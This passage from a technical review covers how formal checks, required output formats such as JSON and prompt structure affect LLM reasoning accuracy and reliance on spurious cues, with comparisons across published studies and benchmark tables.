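Across eight benchmarks, average accuracy rose for all seven models, with gains ranging from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 7.8 points for GPT-4o-mini. The share of answers that were correct and had only verified steps rose much more, from 21.5% to 46.6% for GPT-4o-mini. Part of that larger gain is expected because the same check is used both to choose which steps to keep and to count them as verified.

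Hu and colleagues also tested the solver's verdict and the premise check separately on tax law questions. The premise check relies mostly on GPT-4o-mini's judgement, but it also requires that the premises don't contradict each other. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Model | No checks | Premise check | Solver's verdict | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3 | 71.0 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
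| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 64.0 | 62.5 | 63.6 |

A check that relied mostly on a model's judgement improved final answers about as much as a formal one. All three versions also let the model rewrite steps, and the extra attempts may explain some of the gain. But far more steps passed verification with the formal check, which matters to someone who needs to inspect the reasoning.

### What if the translation is wrong?

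All of the external checks above verify a formal version of the problem or of a step, which a model has to produce from ordinary language. If a spurious cue distorts that translation, the program verifies the wrong problem or step.

In one HANS example, the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" doesn't imply the conclusion "The actor paid the judge". A faithful translation into logic gives paid(judge, actor) for the premise and paid(actor, judge) for the conclusion, and a solver would reject the inference however many words the two sentences share. But if the model relies on word order, it may translate both sentences as paid(actor, judge). The solver will then confirm the inference and produce a formal proof of the wrong answer.

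The missing requirement in the car wash question creates a similar problem. A model could write that the car wash is 100 metres away, that people should walk such short distances, and that the user should therefore walk. The conclusion follows from the premises, and a judge that considers each premise separately might accept both. The checker would need the premise that the car has to be at the car wash to reject the argument, and the model left that premise out.

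One benchmark in Hu and colleagues' results, e-SNLI, has known cues. It adds written explanations to the SNLI dataset, in which contradictions often contain a negation. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 86.1% to 100%, but the other six models' accuracy changed by at most 4 points. These scores don't show whether the solver reduced reliance on negation, because they combine examples where the cue helps with ones where it misleads.

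A program can still catch a bad translation that leads to an impossible result. In the conference problem, where Llama-3-8B ended up with −1 artists, a rule that counts can't be negative would have rejected the answer. No such rule would catch the 3,500 g answer, because that is a possible amount of flour. Catching that error requires rereading the original sentence, which a self-check can do and the programs above can't. Ideally, the second reading should be independent of the first. For instance, a different model could write its own equation without seeing the earlier one, though both models might still misread the sentence in the same way.

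Researchers can use paired items to check whether a cue has affected the translation if they compare the equations instead of the answers. If a model writes an addition both when Ana has 500 g more and when Ben does, it is probably relying on the word "more".

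## What does a required output format cost?

A program can check a model's work only if the work is in a format the program can read, which is why developers often ask models for JSON or enforce a schema. But requiring a format can lower the model's accuracy, and in a structured prompt that loss could outweigh the benefit of better checks.

Suppose a schema for the flour problem has one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. A model could fill them in either order:

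```json
{"answer_in_grams": 3500, "reasoning": "Ana has 500 g more than Ben, so ..."}
{"reasoning": "Ana has 500 g more than Ben, so ...", "answer_in_grams": 2500}
```

If the format puts the answer first, the model has to produce the number directly from the question, and any reasoning it writes afterwards can't change it.

A schema may also leave no room for reasoning. If "answer_in_grams" is the only field and accepts only digits, constrained decoding prevents the model from writing "3 kg = 3,000 g" or any other intermediate step.

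A schema can make answers worse even when it leaves enough room for reasoning. The model has to get the field names, quotation marks and brackets right while it works out the answer, which may make the problem harder to solve. It may also write less reasoning than it otherwise would.

### The dispute over format restrictions

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) drew attention to these drawbacks. They tested five models on three reasoning tasks: GSM8K, Last Letter (join the last letters of several names) and Shuffled Objects (work out where objects end up after a series of swaps). They tried nine prompts for each format to account for the effect of wording.

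The table shows average percentage accuracy on GSM8K for four of the models. The last column gives the percentage of JSON responses that a program couldn't read.

| Model | Ordinary text | JSON requested | Unreadable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 22.8 |

The fifth model, Gemma-2-9B, lost only 2.3 points. Tam and colleagues conclude that format restrictions reduce reasoning ability and that unreadable responses are not the main reason. But for Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-8B, the share of unreadable responses is almost as large as the drop in accuracy, so these two models may have reasoned about as well as before but broken the format. Unreadable responses don't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop, or Llama-3-8B's drop on Last Letter, where accuracy fell from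 70.1% to 28.0% even though almost all responses were readable.

Requiring specific fields seems to have lowered accuracy more than requiring JSON did. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying fields, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on GSM8K and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.7%, about the same as with ordinary text.

The largest drops came with JSON mode, a setting that makes a model output valid JSON. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.8% on Last Letter in this mode, compared with 56.7% in ordinary text. All of its JSON-mode responses put the answer before the reasoning.

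Required formats worked better on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose from a list. On a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in ordinary text and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented some mistakes.

In *Say What You Mean*, a rebuttal published by the constrained-decoding software company .txt, Kurt points out that the prompts were not equivalent. For Llama-3-8B on Last Letter, the JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields.

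Kurt also objects to Tam and colleagues' use of Claude 3 Haiku to extract answers from ordinary text responses. On one set of saved Last Letter responses, Llama-3-8B scored 35% when a program accepted only the exact wording the prompt had asked for, 57% when Claude extracted the answers, and 61% when the program also accepted answers like "e-S-S-E". Since the responses were the same each time, the 26-point difference came entirely from how the answers were extracted.

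Llama-3-8B scored 73% on Last Letter without constrained decoding and 77% with it, using a better prompt that asked for JSON and showed an example. Kurt takes this as evidence that constrained decoding improves accuracy. With 150 questions, though, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the result shows only that constrained decoding did no obvious harm. Both versions asked for JSON, so the comparison also provides little evidence about whether asking for it lowers accuracy.

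Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, compared JSON with ordinary text under prompts that were otherwise as similar as possible. Llama-3-8B did about as well or slightly better with JSON. GPT-4o-mini scored about the same in both formats on GSM8K and Last Letter, but on Shuffled Objects its score fell from 95.1% in ordinary text to 89.8% with an enforced schema. When the prompt included three solved examples, its score on that task fell from 92.7% to 65.9%.

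The rebuttal is right that bad prompts and inconsistent reading of the answers exaggerated the original performance drops, but better prompts didn't eliminate them for every model and task.

### Why a model needs room to reason

In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove that a strict enough output format limits which problems a model can solve. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in a single step. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation in that step, which a circuit with a fixed number of layers of simple gates can reproduce, however long the question is.

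Such circuits probably can't determine, in general, whether a network of one-way links contains a route from one point to another. The proof assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NL, are different, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. This limit no longer applies if the model can write intermediate steps, because it can store partial results in the text and build on them.

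The theorem is about which problems are solvable at all, for inputs of any length, so it doesn't imply that a model will fail at a two-step word problem. It also doesn't apply to a schema with a free-text reasoning field before the answer, and therefore can't explain a loss of accuracy there.

The remedy is to change the grammar so that the model can reason in ordinary text before it answers, and only the final answer expression has to follow the grammar's rules.

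In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, the model has to write a formula for the total price of hiring a vehicle. Some hours are free, the first paid hour has one price, and each later hour costs a multiple of that price. For a five-hour hire with one hour free, at $10 for the first paid hour and $20 for each of the other three, the total is $70. Under full constraints, the model wrote a valid formula, but it would give $110. Without constraints, it reasoned first but wrote a formula that a program couldn't read. With CRANE, it wrote a valid formula that gives $70.

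In the best case, CRANE improved accuracy by 10 points over both fully constrained and unconstrained generation on GSM-Symbolic and a set of logic problems.

### Does the harm come from the request or the enforcement?

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by giving each model the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, with output in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

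The table shows average accuracy in ordinary text, followed by the change in percentage points when the prompt requested a format and when software also enforced it. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the last column covers only JSON.

| Model | Ordinary text | Requested | Also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
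| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

For the six open-weight models (the first six rows), most of the loss came from asking for the format, not from enforcing it. In a comparison with matched prompts, asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Adding examples or a description of the schema to the prompt didn't eliminate the loss.

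The three newest commercial models lost no accuracy when the prompt only requested a format. These are small, inexpensive models, and Lee and colleagues tested none of the largest ones, but the results show that a format request doesn't have to lower accuracy.

GPT-5.4 nano's large drop with enforcement came from formats other than JSON. On the mathematics problems, it scored 29.5% with enforced XML, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt. GPT-5.4 nano often returned valid XML with a placeholder in the answer field, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," instead of solving the problem.

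Lee and colleagues also found that 71% of the open-weight models' formatted responses were shorter than the same model's ordinary response to the same question. Right answers turned wrong most often when the length changed a lot in either direction, which fits the idea that formats cut reasoning short. Still, the overall rate of such changes, about 24% without enforcement, overstates the harm. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so many wrong answers must also have turned right, as happens when a model answers the same question twice.

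Sometimes a format helps by making the model reason before it fills in an answer. In ordinary text, Nemotron 3 Nano often started a logic puzzle by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues, and early mistakes led to others. JSON made it reason in a separate field first, and its accuracy rose. A structured prompt that asks for a complete list of variables at the start could cause the same problem if some of their values depend on reasoning the model hasn't done yet.

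Letting the model answer in ordinary text and convert its answer to the required format in a second step recovered most of the lost accuracy. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and reduced it in 2. Letting the model think at length before its visible response improved accuracy in 43 combinations but reduced it in 11.

### Can enforcement ever hurt?

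Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement can't lower accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same. Their proof compares the probability of the correct answer Y* before and after blocking:

P(Y* with blocking) = P(Y*) / Z*

When software blocks an invalid token, that token's probability goes to the valid ones. This divides the probability of the correct answer, Y*, by Z*, which is the total probability of the valid tokens at each step towards Y*, multiplied across all steps. The division can't make Y* less likely, because Z* is at most 1.

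As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model given the flour problem would write "2500" with probability 0.60, "about 2.5 kg" with probability 0.25 and "3500" with probability 0.15. If the schema accepts only digits, it blocks "about", and the probability of "2500" rises to 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

But the proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a mistake. A person would also have accepted "about 2.5 kg", and by that standard enforcing the format lowers accuracy from 0.85 to 0.80. Whether enforcement helps depends partly on how leniently one reads the unconstrained answers, which was also part of the dispute between Kurt and Tam et al.

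In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the largest gains came from rules about the content of the answer, such as requiring exactly four letters for a Last Letter question with four names. A rule of this kind still couldn't reject 3,500 g in the flour problem.

The proof also assumes the reasoning is fixed, so it doesn't apply when the schema changes how a model reasons. On Last Letter, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77.0% when it reasoned inside JSON and 89.9% when it reasoned freely and software constrained only the answer. Qwen3-8B did better inside JSON, averaging 78.4% compared with 72.4%. Scores varied widely between prompts, especially for Qwen3.5-9B in JSON, where the standard deviation was 27 points.

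*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes more of the accuracy loss to enforcing an output format than to asking for one. In its tests of three models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for GPT-OSS-20B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the evidence against enforcement therefore comes from one older model. An early score of 27.2% for Qwen3-8B was wrong because the test had cut off the model's reasoning before it finished.

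These studies suggest that requesting a format and enforcing it can each lower accuracy, and that which matters more depends on the model. None of them used paired items, so it isn't known whether a format that lowers accuracy also makes a model rely more on spurious cues. It might, if the format leads the model to write less reasoning and answer with its first guess.

### Formatting that competes with the task

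Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found that formatting and problem-solving can interfere with each other, as we would expect if the two compete. Across three families of models and more than 8,000 prompts, models followed formatting instructions 2% to 21% less often when they also had a demanding task. Formatting instructions also lowered one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 93% to 27%. Mittal scored everything with programs, so some of that drop may come from correct answers that the programs marked wrong.

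Compliance fell most, by up to 50%, for instructions about the end of a response. This matters for structured prompts because their checks usually come last. Marking the instruction more clearly and adding a reminder at the end of the prompt restored compliance to 90–100% in many cases.

Adding instructions to a prompt reduces compliance with some kinds of instruction more than others. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models with 36 kinds of instruction. As the number of instructions grew, compliance with those about structure and order fell about twice as fast as compliance with those about words. Compliance with the instruction to produce JSON hardly fell. A model could therefore keep producing valid JSON while it stopped following a required order of steps.

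Model size may explain some of the differences. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a schema uses a larger share of the capacity of models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and warns that an answer can fit the schema and still be wrong. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise reports that JSON doesn't harm strong models with capacity to spare. Llama-3-8B also seems to have been unable to handle an unfamiliar format when it returned empty answers to GSM-Symbolic problems. But size isn't the whole explanation, since Qwen3-32B lost almost as much as Qwen3-8B in Lee and colleagues' tests.

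### The same headings in a longer prompt

Jo's second experiment is an extreme example of instructions interfering with each other. With the four headings in a ten-line prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials. It did much worse when the same headings were inside the prompt of InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews.

That prompt has more than 60 lines. It tells the model to answer as a job candidate, to "lead with specifics", to use exact numbers from the candidate's background and to keep most answers between 30 and 60 words. The model answered "drive" in 0 of 20 trials with one candidate's profile and in 6 of 20 with another's.

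Jo's explanation is that the longer prompt led the model to answer before it reasoned. In a separate test, the response began with the wrong answer, "Short answer: Walk." The model then went through the four headings, identified the missing requirement that the user has to drive the car there, and ended by recommending driving.

The trials themselves fit this explanation less well. Jo also counted how many responses mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash, whatever they recommended. If the headings had worked but come too late, many responses should have mentioned it. Only 7 of 20 did with the second profile, and none did with the first. In most cases, then, the model seems never to have found the requirement, perhaps because 60 words leave little room for four headings. (Jo's program searched for set phrases, so it may have missed some mentions.)

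The experiment didn't isolate the effect of whether the answer or the reasoning comes first. The two prompts also differ in length, the role they give the model, word limit and the position of the headings. The long prompt that Jo prints never explicitly asks for the answer first, and "lead with specifics" could just mean "give concrete examples". The difference between the two profiles is also unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), although both had the same style instructions.

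Adding only "Give your answer first" to the ten-line prompt would test Jo's explanation. Letting the model think before it responds would also be a useful test. Jo's trials had thinking switched off, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments it recovered much of the accuracy lost to formats.

### Tokens and time

A format can make responses cheaper or more expensive. In Tam and colleagues' tests, switching from ordinary text to JSON raised the cost of 1,000 questions from $0.20 to $0.30 for Claude 3 Haiku but lowered it from $0.35 to $0.23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These prices are out of date, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's saving may not have been worthwhile, because on GSM8K it wrote less in JSON and got far fewer answers right.

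Answering in ordinary text and converting the answer in a second step roughly doubles the number of tokens, and the user has to wait for two responses. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses fewer tokens by doing both in one response. The model reasons freely until it produces a chosen trigger token, and software enforces the format from then on. In the group's later experiments, this added fewer than 15 tokens per answer.

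Token counts don't include the time spent enforcing the format. At each step, the software must work out which tokens the schema allows, which takes longer for complex schemas. This work starts with the first token if the whole response is JSON, but only at the final answer if a trigger is used. A structured prompt could also use a trigger, with the quantities, units and checks in ordinary text and only the final answer in a JSON field.

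## Does a prompt format act as a regulariser at test time?

A prompt format that lowers accuracy somewhat could still be worth using if it made a model rely less on spurious cues. Some training methods use a similar trade-off, called regularisation, in which the model fits its training examples less closely so that it does better on new ones. A structured prompt would be a test-time regulariser if it had a similar effect while the model was in use.

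### Regularisation in training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise a loss L(θ), which measures the model's errors on the training examples. Regularised training minimises

L(θ) + λΩ(θ)

The penalty Ω(θ) is larger for more complex solutions, such as those with very large parameters, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. With λ at 0, the model may fit accidents of the training data. If λ is very large, the model is too simple to fit the data well, which is called underfitting. Researchers usually try several values of λ and keep the one that works best on examples held back from training.

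A penalty on complexity doesn't automatically discourage spurious cues, because following a cue may be the simplest solution. "More means add" is simpler than working out who has more than whom. The penalty therefore has to target something else. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) starts from the observation that a model can pick up shortcuts such as the word-overlap rule when researchers train it further on a new task. Its penalty applies to changes in the parameters that mattered most to the model's earlier performance:

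Ω(θ) = Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ⁰ is the value of parameter i before the extra training, and Fᵢ is the parameter's estimated importance. The model did better on both MNLI and HANS with this penalty than with the same training without it.

### From penalties to prompts

A structured prompt leaves θ alone and changes the text that comes before the answer. Let q be the question, f the format, z the intermediate text and a the answer. Then

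P(a | q, f) = Σ_z P(z | q, f) × P(a | z, q, f)

where the sum runs over every text the model might write. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model given the flour problem writes either "Ben = Ana − 500 g", with probability 0.70, or "Ben = Ana + 500 g", with probability 0.30. It answers 2,500 g 95% of the time after the first equation and 5% of the time after the second. Its overall accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68.

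A cue can affect either factor. The word "more" can lead the model to write the wrong equation. Or the model can write the right equation but answer 3,500 g anyway, ignoring the equation as models often ignored their verdicts in SaliTrap. In this example, a format would help much more by improving the equation than by making the model follow it. Always following the equation would raise accuracy only from 0.68 to 0.70, whereas raising the probability of the right equation to 0.90 would raise accuracy to 0.86.

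The formula holds for any prompt that makes a model write before it answers, so it doesn't by itself make a format a regulariser. For that, the format needs something like a penalty. One candidate compares how likely the same text is without the format and with it:

r(z) = log P(z | q) − log P(z | q, f)

Rearranging gives log P(z | q, f) = log P(z | q) − r(z), which looks like a measure of fit minus a penalty. If the wrong equation had a probability of 0.40 without the format and 0.30 with it, its penalty would be log(0.40/0.30) = 0.29. But any change to the prompt produces some r(z), even one that makes answers worse. To counteract the cue, the format would have to give addition a high r(z) when "more" is misleading and a low r(z) when Ben does have 500 g more. A format that made addition less likely in both cases would penalise addition instead of reliance on the word.

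No published paper appears to call a prompt format a test-time regulariser, so the idea is an analogy, not an established result. The closest work regularises other things. *TextReg* (2026) regularises the automatic search for a prompt. When a prompt gets longer and its rules get narrower, the method instructs a language model to merge sentences and generalise the narrow rules. By that standard, the six-part flour prompt is a more complex solution than the plain question. *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies penalties that apply at test time, but they act on learned prompts, which are lists of numbers that a program adjusts for each input, and not on a written format.

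If prompt formats acted as regularisers, a good format should make answers vary less when irrelevant details change. It should also be possible to make the format too strong, and its benefit should depend on what it requires the model to write.

### Do answers vary less when irrelevant details change?

A prompt's format is itself an irrelevant detail that can change a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the capital letters, punctuation, spacing and list numbering of prompts for 53 tasks. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" might become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …". With ten equivalent formats per task, the median gap between a model's best and worst accuracy was 7.5 points, and in the most extreme case LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points. Larger models, more solved examples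 and training to follow instructions didn't eliminate the problem.

A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with a different format about 14% of the time. A structured prompt has more headings and separators than a plain one, so it has more formatting details for a model to react to.

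These models are old, and later work disputes how large the effect was. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 differently worded templates on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when a program scored it by the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation was 28 points. When a second language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores with such a small standard deviation can't differ by more than about 2.5.)

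However, a model's average accuracy can stay the same even if its answers to particular questions depend on the wording, because gains and losses can cancel out. Human graders checked the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark. The 12 responses to a question were all correct or all incorrect for only 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, at least one change of template changed whether the model answered correctly. On GPQA, the hardest set of science questions, the figure was 48%.

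The judge may also be sensitive to its own prompt, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two prompts with the same meaning on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7. Comparing two responses is harder than checking one against a known answer, and Hua and colleagues got nearly the same scores from a different judge, so their conclusion probably holds. But the prompt that asked for step-by-step judging generally produced less consistent verdicts, the opposite of what the regulariser analogy predicts, although ten questions are too few to settle the matter.

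Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared five methods designed to reduce this sensitivity, using eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks. Two of the methods train the model on prompts in many formats. The other three work at test time:

- **Batch Calibration** measures how strongly the model favours each label on average over a batch of questions, and subtracts that preference.
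- **Template Ensembles** average the model's probabilities over several formats.
- **Sensitivity-aware decoding** penalises answers whose probability changes a lot when the input changes slightly.

Batch Calibration did best, raising average accuracy for all eight models and significantly reducing the spread for six. Template Ensembles reduced the spread for four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could distort the average. Training on varied formats raised accuracy greatly but reduced the spread for only one model.

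Newer and larger models varied less across formats. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. The spread for the last two could still reach 8 to 10 points on a single task. A majority vote over several formats lowered their average spread to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and 1.8 for GPT-4.1.

None of these methods makes a model write out variables, units or checks, so the comparison doesn't test a structured prompt. The most relevant evidence is still the two robustness tests of QuaSAR, whose results had no error bars.

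### Is there anything like λ?

Sensitivity-aware decoding has a real penalty with an adjustable weight. It chooses the answer y with the highest value of

αP(y | x) − (1 − α)s

where P(y | x) is the answer's probability given the input x, and s measures how much that probability varies when random words in the input change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,500 g has a probability of 0.55 and a sensitivity of 0.30, while 2,500 g has 0.45 and 0.05. With α = 1, the penalty has no effect and 3,500 g wins. With α = 0.5, the scores are 0.125 and 0.20, so 2,500 g wins. With α = 0, only stability counts. An absurd answer that is almost impossible under every version of the input has a sensitivity near zero and could beat both. That is the test-time equivalent of underfitting.

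Seleznyov and colleagues used a simplified version, which came last on average among the five methods they ranked, behind ordinary prompting with two solved examples. One likely weakness is that random changes also alter words that matter. If "more" becomes "fewer", the answer to the flour problem should change, but the method penalises that change.

A written format has no such setting. One could add fields, make the instructions stricter or ask for more checks, but each change also alters what the model has to do. *Spurious Prompts*, a 2026 study of prompts that don't mention their task, shows how irregular the result can be. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, built up a prompt for a small model one part at a time. The first three additions raised accuracy on a set of murder mysteries, the next two lowered it, and the last produced the largest gain. Turning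 up λ would normally help up to a point and then hurt. (The scores seem to come from only 50 questions, so some of these ups and downs may be noise.)

The number of solved examples in a prompt is easier to vary. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026), a few examples sharply improved Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K, but adding more helped little. On DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic, accuracy kept improving with more examples. But examples give a model information about the task, so adding them is more like adding training data than strengthening a regularisation penalty.

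The number of reasoning steps is another candidate, with some mathematical support. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) analyses a much simplified model that estimates unknown weights from examples in its prompt. Each reasoning step updates this estimate like a step of gradient descent, the standard method for minimising a loss. Starting from zero, the model recovers a share 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ of the true weights after k steps, where c depends on how strongly the examples vary in a given direction. Three steps recover 87.5% when c = 0.5, but only 27% when c = 0.1.

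Stopping gradient descent early is a well-known form of regularisation that keeps the weights small in directions that the data barely constrain. One could therefore treat the number of steps as setting the regularisation strength, though the paper does not claim this. But this does not fit the analogy with prompt formats, because each extra step weakens the regularisation, whereas a more demanding format is supposed to strengthen it.

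A format can be too demanding, as when Llama-3-8B returned empty answers, but underfitting specifically means that a model has learned too simple a rule. To find an equivalent of λ, the regularisation strength, researchers would have to vary one requirement in steps and test whether reliance on the cue falls before overall accuracy does. None of the studies of structured prompts has done this.

### Does it matter what the format asks for?

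If units, types and checks reduce reliance on cues, then a prompt without them should work less well. Batorski and colleagues provide a reason for doubt. They searched for prompts that had nothing to do with the task but still raised accuracy:

1. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote 24 prompts in styles such as rituals, watch logs and classified memos.
2. A program rejected any that contained forbidden words. For mathematics problems, these included "number" and "calculate".
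3. The remaining prompts competed on training questions with known answers, and the language model wrote 24 new variations on the best five. This happened three times.
4. Separate questions decided which prompt to keep, and a further set measured its final accuracy.

The table shows average percentage accuracy on seven benchmarks. Chain-of-thought and Plan-and-Solve, which asks for a plan, are fixed prompts. PromptWizard also searches for a prompt, but its prompt can mention the task.

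| Model | Chain-of-thought | Plan-and-Solve | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 35.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.9 | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 41.1 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

The unrelated prompts did about as well as the best of the others for the two smaller models, and clearly better for Qwen3.5-27B. A single unrelated prompt for all seven benchmarks also averaged 73.3% with that model, so the effect doesn't depend on tailoring a prompt to each task.

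The prompts are more relevant to the task than they look. Under the instructions for writing them, each prompt was meant to "subtly induce a disciplined response style" and had to tell the model to answer the question directly and put the answer on a final line in a fixed form. The word filter removes the topic of the task but not these directions on how to answer. The search also used labelled questions to choose among dozens of candidate prompts, an advantage that chain-of-thought and Plan-and-Solve didn't have.

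Some of the gain may not come from better reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83.1% on GSM8K with chain-of-thought and 92.0% with the unrelated prompt. The first score is surprisingly low, since GPT-4 had already done better in 2023. If some responses were cut off or the scoring program couldn't read the answers, a prompt that encouraged short responses and a clear final line would raise the score without improving the model's reasoning. The final line seems to matter a lot. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.1% on GSM8K when Batorski and colleagues used prompts they had found for OLMo-3-7B on medical multiple-choice questions. Those prompts presumably asked for a letter, but GSM8K answers are numbers.

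They also tested prompts that were mostly gibberish, apart from a few ordinary words and the rule about the final line. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish, 54.4% with a readable unrelated prompt and 41.1% with the best ordinary prompt. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, gibberish and the readable unrelated prompt both did worse than the best ordinary one. For Llama-3.2-1B, the paper's comparison makes gibberish look slightly better than the best ordinary prompt, at 29.3% against 28.9%, but the main results include an ordinary prompt that scored 40.0%.

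A structured prompt could therefore beat chain-of-thought for reasons unrelated to its headings. The experiments didn't test whether asking for units or types helps, because none of the prompts asked for them. The results also don't show whether the unrelated prompts changed how much the models relied on cues, because the benchmarks have no paired items.

In an earlier study, *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) altered the solved examples in chain-of-thought prompts piece by piece and measured how well PaLM-62B, a Google model, then solved new problems. In one example, Shawn has 5 toys and gets 4 more, so 5 + 4 = 9. They replaced the numbers with Greek letters, giving α + λ = π, or with decimals. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

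| Examples in the prompt | School word problems | Sorting numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1 | 46.0 |
| Normal reasoning | 27.4 | 60.6 |
| Greek letters for numbers | 25.7 | 61.8 |
| Unusual numbers | 28.2 | 80.0 |

The model did almost as well when placeholders replaced the numbers in the examples. But deleting the numbers entirely removed the benefit of the reasoning, as did removing either the equations or the surrounding text. According to Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, it hardly mattered whether the equations were correct. They suggest that the examples mainly show the model which parts of a question to copy into its answer, rather than how to solve it.

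The model needed these prompts to give it a slot for each number and an equation to put it in, but the demonstrations didn't have to be correct. A unit field might similarly prompt the model to copy "500 g" from the problem, which would help it keep the unit but not decide whether to add or subtract. This model solved barely a quarter of the word problems, so newer models may use examples differently.

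Jo's car wash experiment is better evidence that content matters, because the headings worked and the role alone didn't. However, the experiment didn't test unrelated headings for comparison.

### What a prompt changes inside a model

A prompt can change how a model represents the same text without changing any of the model's parameters. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave three language models the same stories with different questions, such as what a story's topic was or what emotion it expressed. They did the same with images, using three models that can process them. At each layer, a model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. The question barely affected the hidden state in the early layers, but its effect grew steadily towards the last layers. When the question was about emotion, the hidden states for stories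 with the same emotion ended up closer together.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte then asked how simple a rule could be and still turn the states under one question into the states under another. The simplest rule adds the same numbers to every state. More flexible ones also rotate the states, stretch them or mix their dimensions. To test each rule, they applied it to the hidden state for a new story and let the model continue. Shifting, rotating and uniformly scaling the states explained much of the change. But only a rule that could mix dimensions came close to reproducing how the stories were grouped under the second question and also brought the models' answers closer to the ones they gave under that question.

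The difference matters for selectivity. Let x₁ and x₂ be a model's states for the two versions of a paired item. A shift b moves both in the same way, so the difference between them stays the same:

(x₁ + b) − (x₂ + b) = x₁ − x₂

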